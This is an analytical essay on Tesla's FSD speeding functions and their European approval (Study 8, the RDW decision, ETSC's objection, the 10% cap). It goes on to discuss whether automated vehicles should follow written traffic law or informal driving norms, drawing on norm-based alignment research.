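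InsideEVs reported that Tesla responded to critics of the offset by saying the human driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time. That settles who pays the fine, but it does little to limit speeding, because the driver who might correct the car is the one who chose the offset.

### Study 8

The last of the eight studies in Tesla's published case for FSD dealt with the fifth request. Tesla took 708 random samples from its engineering test cars in Europe. In each, the software had raised its maximum speed above the detected limit, the car was exceeding that limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction ahead or behind.

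Tesla then dropped 28 samples in which the car or the surrounding traffic was moving slower than 25 km/h. In the remaining 680, it compared the car's speed with the median speed of nearby vehicles and the speed of the fastest one. The car was at or below the median in 668 samples (98%). In the other 12, it was slightly above the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle.

Tesla's summary of the study fairly applies the 98% figure to "high-speed cases" among the 708 samples. It also says the car stayed within the speed of the fastest vehicle in 99.9% of cases, but the full text reports no exceptions. One exception among 708 would give 99.86%. If there was one, it must have been among the 28 slow samples, because any car that exceeded the fastest vehicle would also have exceeded the median.

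The study is reasonable evidence that the function did not make the test cars race ahead of other traffic. It cannot show much else:

- **Empty roads:** Every sample had another vehicle nearby, so the study does not reveal what the car does when the traffic it was following turns off.
- **Cars in a queue:** A car cannot drive faster than the vehicle directly ahead of it for long. Where that was the only vehicle nearby, a speed at or near the median was almost guaranteed.
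- **Misread limits:** Tesla concluded that the function "corrects for incorrect speed limit determination", but it compared the car's speed with the detected limit and not with the real one. It therefore did not count how often the software had made a mistake and how often the traffic was speeding.
- **The speed offset:** Tesla sampled only moments when the software had raised the maximum, not the effect of a driver's standing offset.
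- **Customers:** The cars belonged to Tesla's engineering fleet, whose drivers have training and instructions that owners lack.

The largest gap in Tesla's evidence is on safety. Article 39 requires proof that the exemption is at least as safe as the rule it replaces, which here means comparing cars that follow the traffic with cars that keep to the limit. Tesla instead measured whether its car was no faster than the median vehicle around it. Whenever the car met that test while over the detected limit, at least half of the surrounding vehicles were over that limit too. A car in the middle of a line of traffic doing 75 in a 50 zone would pass. A better study would have recorded the real limits and compared crashes, or at least emergency braking, with the function on and off.

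Tesla's other studies do measure crashes, but they test FSD as a whole, so they don't isolate the effect of exceeding the limit. In North America, FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than people driving Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledged that it had not controlled for traffic density, weather or time of day, so drivers may have used FSD when driving was easier. In Europe, Tesla's test cars had no collisions caused by FSD in about a million miles, which is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 330,000 miles.

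### The Dutch approval and the reaction

RDW approved FSD in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026, after testing it for more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary debate in June, described more than 1,000 test runs over 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD, checked Tesla's statistics, and compared the test cars with recent Teslas that did not have the software. RDW concluded that FSD was at least as safe as other driver assistance, partly because it monitors the driver strictly.

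RDW changed Tesla's reporting requirement from yearly to monthly. By the time of the explanation, nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Western Europe has a few traffic deaths per billion kilometres, so a death would be unlikely in 24 million kilometres even if the software were no safer than an ordinary driver.

The authority did not publish the data behind its decision, citing commercially sensitive information. Its general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." ETSC asked for the evidence and asked whether the parts of FSD outside the exemptions met Regulation 171, a question that became important in the autumn.

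Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* reported in May that other regulators had doubts, citing emails obtained through public records requests. Hans Nordin, an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency, wrote on 15 April that he was "quite surprised" that Tesla allowed the software to speed, and thought regulators should not permit it. Juhola had asked in January whether Tesla was really introducing hands-free driving on icy roads with an 80 km/h limit. Others were impressed, including Frank Schack Rasmussen, a Danish regulator, who wrote that the cars "did perform very well" in Copenhagen's rush hour.

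Tesla lobbied hard for approval of FSD. Four days after the Dutch decision, one of its policy managers pressed the Swedish authorities to approve the system, although they had not yet seen any documents. Musk had encouraged owners to put pressure on regulators, and so many wrote in that Ivan Komusanac, another Tesla policy manager, apologised to a Norwegian official and conceded that such emails are "usually not helpful".

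Sweden took the firmest position on speed. The Swedish Transport Administration objected in an April letter, and in June a spokesperson said they understood that Sweden's representative would vote in favour only "if Tesla's speeding functionality is removed". The Transport Agency, a separate body that casts Sweden's vote, said it was still working out a Swedish position.

By mid-June, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had followed the Netherlands in approving FSD without waiting for the committee. An Estonian official told Reuters that speeding remained a concern, but that the country had approved FSD because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility, according to Claims Journal (2026). Estonia and Sweden largely agreed about the risk, but Estonia treated speeding as the driver's offence, as the law does with cruise control, while Sweden objected to a manufacturer supplying the means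 to speed.

### ETSC's legal objection

On 29 September, ahead of committee discussions, ETSC called on the EU to reject both speed functions, setting out its position in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). Its strongest point was procedural. According to Týden.cz's *Spor o Tesla FSD v Evropě sílí* (2026), a Czech report of the Reuters story, Tesla had requested an exemption for contextual max speed but never for the speed offset.

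Tesla's list of requests supports ETSC on this. The fifth request describes software that adjusts its own maximum to the traffic, and does not mention a percentage set by the driver. Article 39 lets an authority set aside the rules for which the manufacturer has sought an exemption and shown equivalent safety. If the ban on default offsets still applied to FSD, nobody had justified an exemption from it, and Study 8 could not have justified one because it did not test the offset. Tesla did not immediately respond to the story. A margin of 50% has nothing to do with speedometer accuracy, which weakens the possible defence that the offset counts as a tolerance.

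Musk said that delaying approval would lead to deaths. That argument depends on FSD as a whole being safer than human drivers. The two speed functions could be removed from FSD, and Sweden's condition implied that removing them could win Tesla votes sooner.

France, one of the most outspoken critics of how FSD handles speed and driver monitoring, first said it would oppose the software in its existing form. In September it decided to run its own tests. Germany also pressed Tesla for changes.

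### From 50% to 10%

On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved changes Tesla had requested (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The changes cut the maximum margin over the speed limit from 50% to 10%. Tesla also tightened its driver monitoring and renamed the software Tesla Assisted Driving. In the 2023 American recall, Tesla had removed the fixed offset but kept the percentage one, without a cap nearly as low.

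The new number undercuts both of the reasons that Traficom had reported for having an offset. The speed data from the European countries in the *Trendline* project show how:

| Situation | Speed the car would need | Within a 50% offset? | Within a 10% offset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch motorway with a 100 km/h limit, keeping up with the average car | 106 km/h | Yes | Yes |
| Polish town with a 50 km/h limit, keeping up with the average car | 59 km/h | Yes | No, at most 55 |
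| Software detects 80 km/h where the limit is 100 | 100 km/h | Yes | No, at most 88 |
| Driver wants to do 70 km/h in a 50 zone | 70 km/h | Yes | No, at most 55 |

With a 10% offset, the car can match drivers who speed a little, but no longer traffic that speeds a lot, and the offset is too small to make up for most misread signs. The offset is close to the leeway that people already give one another, such as the British police guideline of 10% plus 2 mph, or the assumption in Regulation 171 that approaching drivers may be speeding by 10%.

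Police officers decide whether to tolerate speeding after it happens, whereas the speeding margin in Tesla's approval applies in advance. It also applies in every country that recognises the approval, even though police tolerance varies between them. A vehicle authority has accepted a specific amount of speeding as a product feature, although no European legislature had raised speed limits to allow human drivers the same margin.

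Drivers who use the full 10% that the cap allows are still breaking the speed limit and can still get a ticket. PACTS's objection in Britain to letting software use the police margin applies here too. If every driver on a road used the whole 10%, the power model would predict about a fifth more injury accidents than if they all kept to the limit.

The cap also did not resolve ETSC's legal objection, since an offset of 10% is still a default offset. It did not meet the Swedish Transport Administration's demand to remove the speeding function altogether, either. Accounts of the cap's scope differ. Afonso described a limit on how far the software can exceed the speed limit, which would include contextual max speed. Reuters described a cut in the maximum speed offset, which might still allow cars using contextual max speed to follow faster traffic.

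### Before the committee vote

The committee had been due to discuss Tesla's application in November, but on 25 November a Commission spokesperson said the meeting would take place on 15 December instead, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, described a vote on that date as possible but not certain. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reported that the Commission had also confirmed that Tesla would have to make further safety changes before receiving EU-wide approval.

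On 4 December the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced that France would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The ministry had asked Tesla to monitor the software more closely in France and respond promptly to feedback from drivers there. Musk had said the day before that he expected EU approval by the end of the month.

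France's support made approval much more likely. Approval required votes from 15 states with 65% of the EU's population. By then nearly a dozen countries had approved the software nationally, but most were small, so their votes would help more with the first requirement than the second. France and Germany have about a third of the EU's population, so the other 25 countries together could only just reach 65% without them. Claims Journal did not report how Germany would vote.

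As of 5 December the committee had not voted. If it approves the software, the Commission will have to decide how much of the exemption to write into the rules for all manufacturers. That decision would clearly cover contextual max speed, but it is less clear whether it would cover the 10% offset, because Tesla never asked for an exemption for it.

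## Arguments over copying common practice

The European vote will decide whether one company's software may sometimes exceed the speed limit. Since the first test cars, engineers, lawyers and social scientists have argued over the wider question of whether automated vehicles should copy drivers' habits at all.

### Predictability and discretion

Drivers avoid one another largely by guessing, from habit, what others will do. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers who follow informal norms are easier for others to predict. People also interpret what an automated car does, so one that obeys the law too rigidly can mislead them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a car that waits a strict three seconds at a stop sign while other drivers wonder why it hasn't moved.

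This example is weaker than the principle behind it. California's code requires a stop but sets no minimum time, so a car can halt for an instant and go. Other drivers are confused by the wait, which the law does not require. They can also learn to predict a car that behaves differently from them. A Waymo is recognizable by its sensors, and people who meet one every day can learn that it always stops. A private car running driver assistance looks like any other car, so the argument from predictability is stronger for those cars.

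Traffic law also relies on drivers' judgment. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) traces the history of Britain's Highway Code, whose first edition in 1931 described itself as a code of good manners. The present edition tells drivers to adapt to conditions, and police enforce the speed limit with some leeway. In an earlier survey that one of the researchers worked on, 88% of 8,971 people in 15 countries agreed that the road has unwritten rules. Tennant and colleagues also mention employees who "work to rule", protesting by following their contracts to the letter. The protest works because their jobs depend on unwritten practices. A car programmed with only the traffic code would likewise follow the written rules without the informal practices that driving depends on.

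But much of this discretion involves taking more care than the written rule requires. Under the Highway Code, drivers should go slower than the limit on a bad road, and a driver who lets someone into a queue is giving up priority. Neither example supports rolling through a stop sign. Informal arrangements also depend on the law as a fallback. Two drivers can settle who goes first with a wave, but if they collide, a court will ask who had priority. Software can therefore give up its own priority quite freely, but has much less justification for taking someone else's.

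### One habit across a fleet

A person who rolls through a stop sign adds very little to a habit that millions share. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose a theory of how people judge what behaviour suits a situation. They argue that no one person can change a norm among strangers, because that takes collective action.

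Unlike a single driver, a manufacturer can change what people in a town see other cars do. Suppose that 20% of drivers in a town stop fully at stop signs, and that software comes to drive 30% of the cars. The share of full stops falls to 14% if the software always rolls through, and rises to 44% if it always stops. The New Zealand study suggests that rolling would spread to other drivers more readily than stopping.

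Tennant and colleagues expect software to turn flexible rules into strict ones that are the same everywhere. Uniformity also has advantages. Tesla removed its rolling-stop feature from more than 50,000 cars with one update, and no road safety campaign could change human drivers that way. A policy of obeying the law is also repeated across a fleet, along with its side effects, as happened when cautious taxis blocked streets in San Francisco. The size of a fleet is a reason to examine either policy closely before release, whether it copies common practice or follows the law, but it does not show which one is right.

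In the British consultation, Phil Goodwin raised the related objection that people tolerate rule-breaking by human drivers because humans are fallible. A design team has months to think, so it doesn't have that excuse.

Only some of the speeding that police tolerate is accidental. A driver who does 75 in a 65 zone usually means to, and officers let most such drivers go because they cannot stop everyone. The law also excuses some deliberate breaches, such as crossing a line to avoid a child, so a breach is not wrong merely because it was planned. But a planned breach needs a reason that holds every time the software repeats it. Avoiding a collision is such a reason. Saving three seconds might be one on some streets, but a company would have to defend it publicly.

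### Who makes the rules, and for whom

Someone who thinks cars go too fast down their street can ask the council for a lower limit and vote against councillors who refuse, but there is no formal way to repeal a custom. Leibo and colleagues take this contrast from legal theory, including the work of the philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Legal systems contain rules for changing rules, whereas unwritten norms shift gradually as people copy and criticize one another. When a company builds a custom into software, people can complain to the company, but it doesn't have to give them a vote and often doesn't have to reply.

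Traffic law can be biased even though public institutions make it. Motoring clubs advertised inside the covers of the 1931 Highway Code. The Code's architect, Mervyn O'Gorman, was vice-chairman of one of these clubs, and he urged tolerance for speeding drivers and tighter control over how pedestrians crossed the road. Still, a legislature can reverse itself, as Britain's did when it removed speed limits in 1930 and introduced a 30 mph limit for urban areas four years later.

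Customs have favoured drivers at least as much. Tennant and colleagues cite the historian Peter Norton's account of American streets in the 1920s, when most people on foot gave way to cars out of practical necessity. This helped people who claimed that pedestrians did not belong in the street. Pedestrians still hurry over crossings even when they have priority. Studies have found that drivers of expensive cars give way less often in some places, and that drivers yield less often to pedestrians from some racial groups.

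A network trained on ordinary driving could learn all of this. If a pedestrian's appearance helps to predict whether drivers will yield, training rewards the network for using it, even if no engineer intends that. This also shows a weakness in treating drivers' expectations as the test of a norm, since drivers can come to expect one another to edge into crosswalks without any pedestrian having accepted it.

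Defenders of common practice can answer that the formal rules also favour cars, as the ban on jaywalking does. Some customs also help pedestrians, as when a driver stops for someone waiting where there is no crossing, and an automated car can adopt these without breaking any rule. At a marked crossing, however, the law often gives pedestrians a priority that custom weakens, so copying drivers there would make pedestrians worse off.

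### What road users say they want

Companies have a commercial reason to copy human drivers, because riders may avoid a car that drives oddly and other people may resent it. The evidence on what people want is limited and partly contradictory. The RAC's poll suggested that most British drivers would tolerate some speeding by automated vehicles, though its questions favoured that answer.

Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021) ran eight focus groups with 65 people in the Bristol area for *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?* The groups met soon after two fatal crashes in March 2018, one of which involved an Uber test car and a pedestrian. Most participants initially expected automated cars to follow the Highway Code, and many welcomed this. Looking at the code's picture of a car overtaking a bicycle with plenty of room, one cyclist said, "I wish I did get overtaken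 like that."

Opinions became more complicated when the groups discussed junctions. One participant said that traffic flow "depends on people taking chances" and imagined a safety-minded car waiting two days to pull out. Another asked whether software could take a "calculated risk". A driver admitted they would probably pull out in front of a driverless car, knowing it would stop and "there is no one to yell at me". One group described students on their phones who have priority at a crossing but let a car go first with a glance. A participant called this "consensual breaking of the rules" and wondered how a machine would manage it.

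These wishes conflict less than they appear to, because people wanted strictness about speed and passing distance, and flexibility about edging out and taking turns, where the law already leaves room. The student at the crossing gives up their own priority, which harms nobody else. A cyclist whom the sensors missed at a seemingly empty four-way stop has given no such consent. However, the participants were more educated than the general population and were mostly guessing about cars they had never encountered.

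San Francisco residents had encountered driverless cars on their streets. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (Nordhoff, 2023) analysed 325 comments that people sent to the California Public Utilities Commission between February 2020 and August 2023 about letting driverless taxis charge fares. Critics who called the cars unpredictable often described sudden stops in the road for no visible reason. Others reported cars running a stop sign, failing to yield at crosswalks, or signalling one way and going another. Several objected that police could not cite the cars, or that nobody had asked residents before testing on their streets.

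Some supporters liked that the cars did not drive like people. A cyclist who had been hit by drivers several times praised the cars for stopping fully at every stop sign "(no rolling stops)" and never speeding. A passenger who had taken about fifty trips compared them to "big orange cows" and liked that they were not aggressive. Critics and supporters disagreed about how well the cars drove, but many on both sides wanted them to obey the law.

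A pedestrian complained that a Waymo had begun its right turn before they reached the far kerb. Two years later, Waymo confirmed that it had been deliberately testing this kind of early start.

Nordhoff's counts cannot show how common each view was, though the comments are some evidence of what bothers people on the street. The program counted a theme only when a sentence contained at least two listed keywords, so it counted no comments about illegal driving even though Nordhoff quotes several. People who write to a regulator also tend to feel strongly.

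Riders and bystanders are often the same people at different times. Cossette Drossler was impatient with Waymos at stop signs but wary of letting them roll through. A company that surveys only its passengers would miss the concerns people have as bystanders.

### Changing the rule to fit the practice

If a common practice is safe, legislators could make it legal, as Alain Kornhauser proposed for speed limits. An engineer at a self-driving company went further, telling Tennant and colleagues that his company's driving rules would be safer and more logical than the existing ones and asking, "why wouldn't we change the law to follow these rules?"

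Changing the rule removes the conflict between law and practice for everyone, including human drivers, and leaves a public record of the reasons. Idaho did this in 1982 by letting cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs. For cars, the change may not require a new statute, since a town that considers a corner safe can replace its stop sign with a yield sign, which an automated car could lawfully roll through. Britain reserves stop signs for junctions where drivers cannot see well and uses give-way signs or markings at most others.

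It is hard to establish that a common practice is safe, and for whom. Nobody has measured the risk of rolling stops well enough to show whether they are safe. A practice may also be safe for a car with cameras on every side but unsafe for a tired person looking one way at a time, and a rule for everybody has to suit the tired person. A separate rule for software would avoid this problem, but many respondents to the British consultation opposed separate rules.

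Changing a speed limit barely changes actual speeds, so raising one to match the traffic might mostly legalise what drivers already do. Yet most American drivers prefer roughly the present limits, with some leeway. People can be comfortable with a limit that they expect to exceed by a little, but a programmer has to set an exact margin, such as the 10% in Tesla's European software.

Tennant and colleagues worry about who would be worse off if the law were changed to suit the software. The 1931 Highway Code made pedestrians responsible for their own safety, and some promoters of automated cars have suggested that pedestrians carry radio tags so that sensors can detect them. Rewriting the rules publicly could also help people the old rules neglected. Software could keep an exact minimum distance when passing a bicycle, a rule that police have never been able to enforce consistently. Tennant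 and colleagues therefore want a democratic debate about the rules instead of discussions among specialists in technical standards.

### Norm-based alignment at an empty four-way stop

Some alignment researchers think AI systems should follow shared norms, and stop signs are a hard case for their proposals. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the common aim of satisfying human preferences. Preferences change, depend on context and reflect pressure from other people, and adding them up across a population can expose a minority to harm. They would instead align each system with standards suited to its role that "we collectively forge and negotiate", such as social, legal and moral norms.

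Their only remark about driving is that "self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road". They offer it as an obvious example, alongside assistants that avoid harmful language, and do not consider conflicts between written and unwritten rules. "Rules of the road" most naturally means the written ones, so the car would stop. But they argue that authority comes from agreement among the people affected, so the written rule matters mainly as evidence of that agreement.

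Where no agreement exists, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following norms that people would hypothetically accept. At the empty junction, the question is whether passengers, cyclists and pedestrians would all accept a car that rolls through at 5 mph. The answer depends on how one compares their interests. By the rough calculation for Tesla's feature, its record was compatible with as many as one crash in 900,000 rolling stops. If each roll saves 2.5 seconds, 900,000 rolls save 625 hours. Someone who adds up preferences might decide that this saving outweighs one crash.

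Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. Scanlon generally compares people's complaints one by one instead of adding up small benefits. A cyclist with a broken leg has a much stronger complaint than any passenger who arrives 2.5 seconds later, so by this comparison the car should stop. The argument is not conclusive, because nobody knows in advance which cyclist will be hurt. Each person faces only a tiny risk, and people accept larger risks for small conveniences. However, a pedestrian who never rides in such cars would still have reason to ask what they get in return.

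Another of their proposals, which is easier to apply, is to give more weight in judgments about harm to the views of the people most exposed to it, who also tend to know more about it. A company could ask cyclists and pedestrians, as well as passengers, to choose which recorded drives count as good examples for training.

Leibo and colleagues define a behaviour as normative when strangers share a pattern of approving of it or disapproving of the alternative. Their example is a road with a posted limit of 65 mph and an unwritten norm of 75. Both are norms by this definition, since police can ticket a driver who does 75 and other drivers may honk at one who does 65. A person might do 65 one day out of a sense of being law-abiding and 75 the next because they are in a hurry, and Leibo and colleagues see no need to decide the same way every day.

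A company has to decide whether its cars will follow unwritten norms or the law, or at least how often they will follow each. Leibo and colleagues expect people to follow unwritten norms in private, and laws when the state is likely to enforce them. On this theory, a person alone at an empty four-way stop would roll through it. An automated car's driving is never quite private, because the car records what it does and a regulator can ask for the records. The theory therefore predicts that a company will make its cars stop, for fear of the regulator.

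| Basis for choosing | What the car does at the empty stop | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger's preference | Rolls, if the passenger would | The passenger wants to save time |
| The written rules for the car's role | Stops | The law is what people negotiated |
| Hypothetical agreement | Probably stops | A person at risk could reasonably object |
| Appropriateness, as for a person alone | Rolls | Habit wins when nobody will object |
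| Appropriateness, as for a company | Stops | The regulator is likely to act |

The last row describes the American record fairly well. Musk says regulatory pressure led Tesla to make its software come to a full stop at stop signs, while Tesla still lets its cars speed. But predicting what people will do under threat of punishment does not justify their choice. If NHTSA had ignored the rolling stop, the same reasoning would have favoured keeping it.

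*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) develops this account and uses the side of the road people drive on as an example of a convention. Law and habit agree in that case, but where they conflict, the paper predicts that ingrained norms will usually override explicit ones. It compares this with language models, where changing the network's internal numbers alters behaviour more reliably than giving it instructions. If driving software works the same way, telling a network trained on rolling stops to obey the law may not be enough, and engineers would need to train it on lawful stops.

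Software trained on driving norms also goes out of date quickly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that common methods of training language models capture people's judgments at one moment and do not update afterwards. Software trained on Portuguese motorway drivers before they recently slowed down would have kept speeding.

An engineer instructed to "follow the norms" still does not know what to do at the four-way stop, because the statute requires a full stop and most drivers expect cars to roll through. Legal systems settle which rules count through what Hart called a rule of recognition, such as the British rule that whatever Parliament enacts is law. Road customs have no equivalent, so someone has to decide whether authority belongs to the legislature, the drivers nearby or the people at risk.

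Lawmakers have begun to decide which driving norms automated vehicles should follow through the legal standards they set. A standard based on a careful human driver leaves open whose idea of care applies unless lawmakers define it, as Britain's draft principles do. Where the law doesn't address a practice or nobody enforces it, whoever selects the training data decides.
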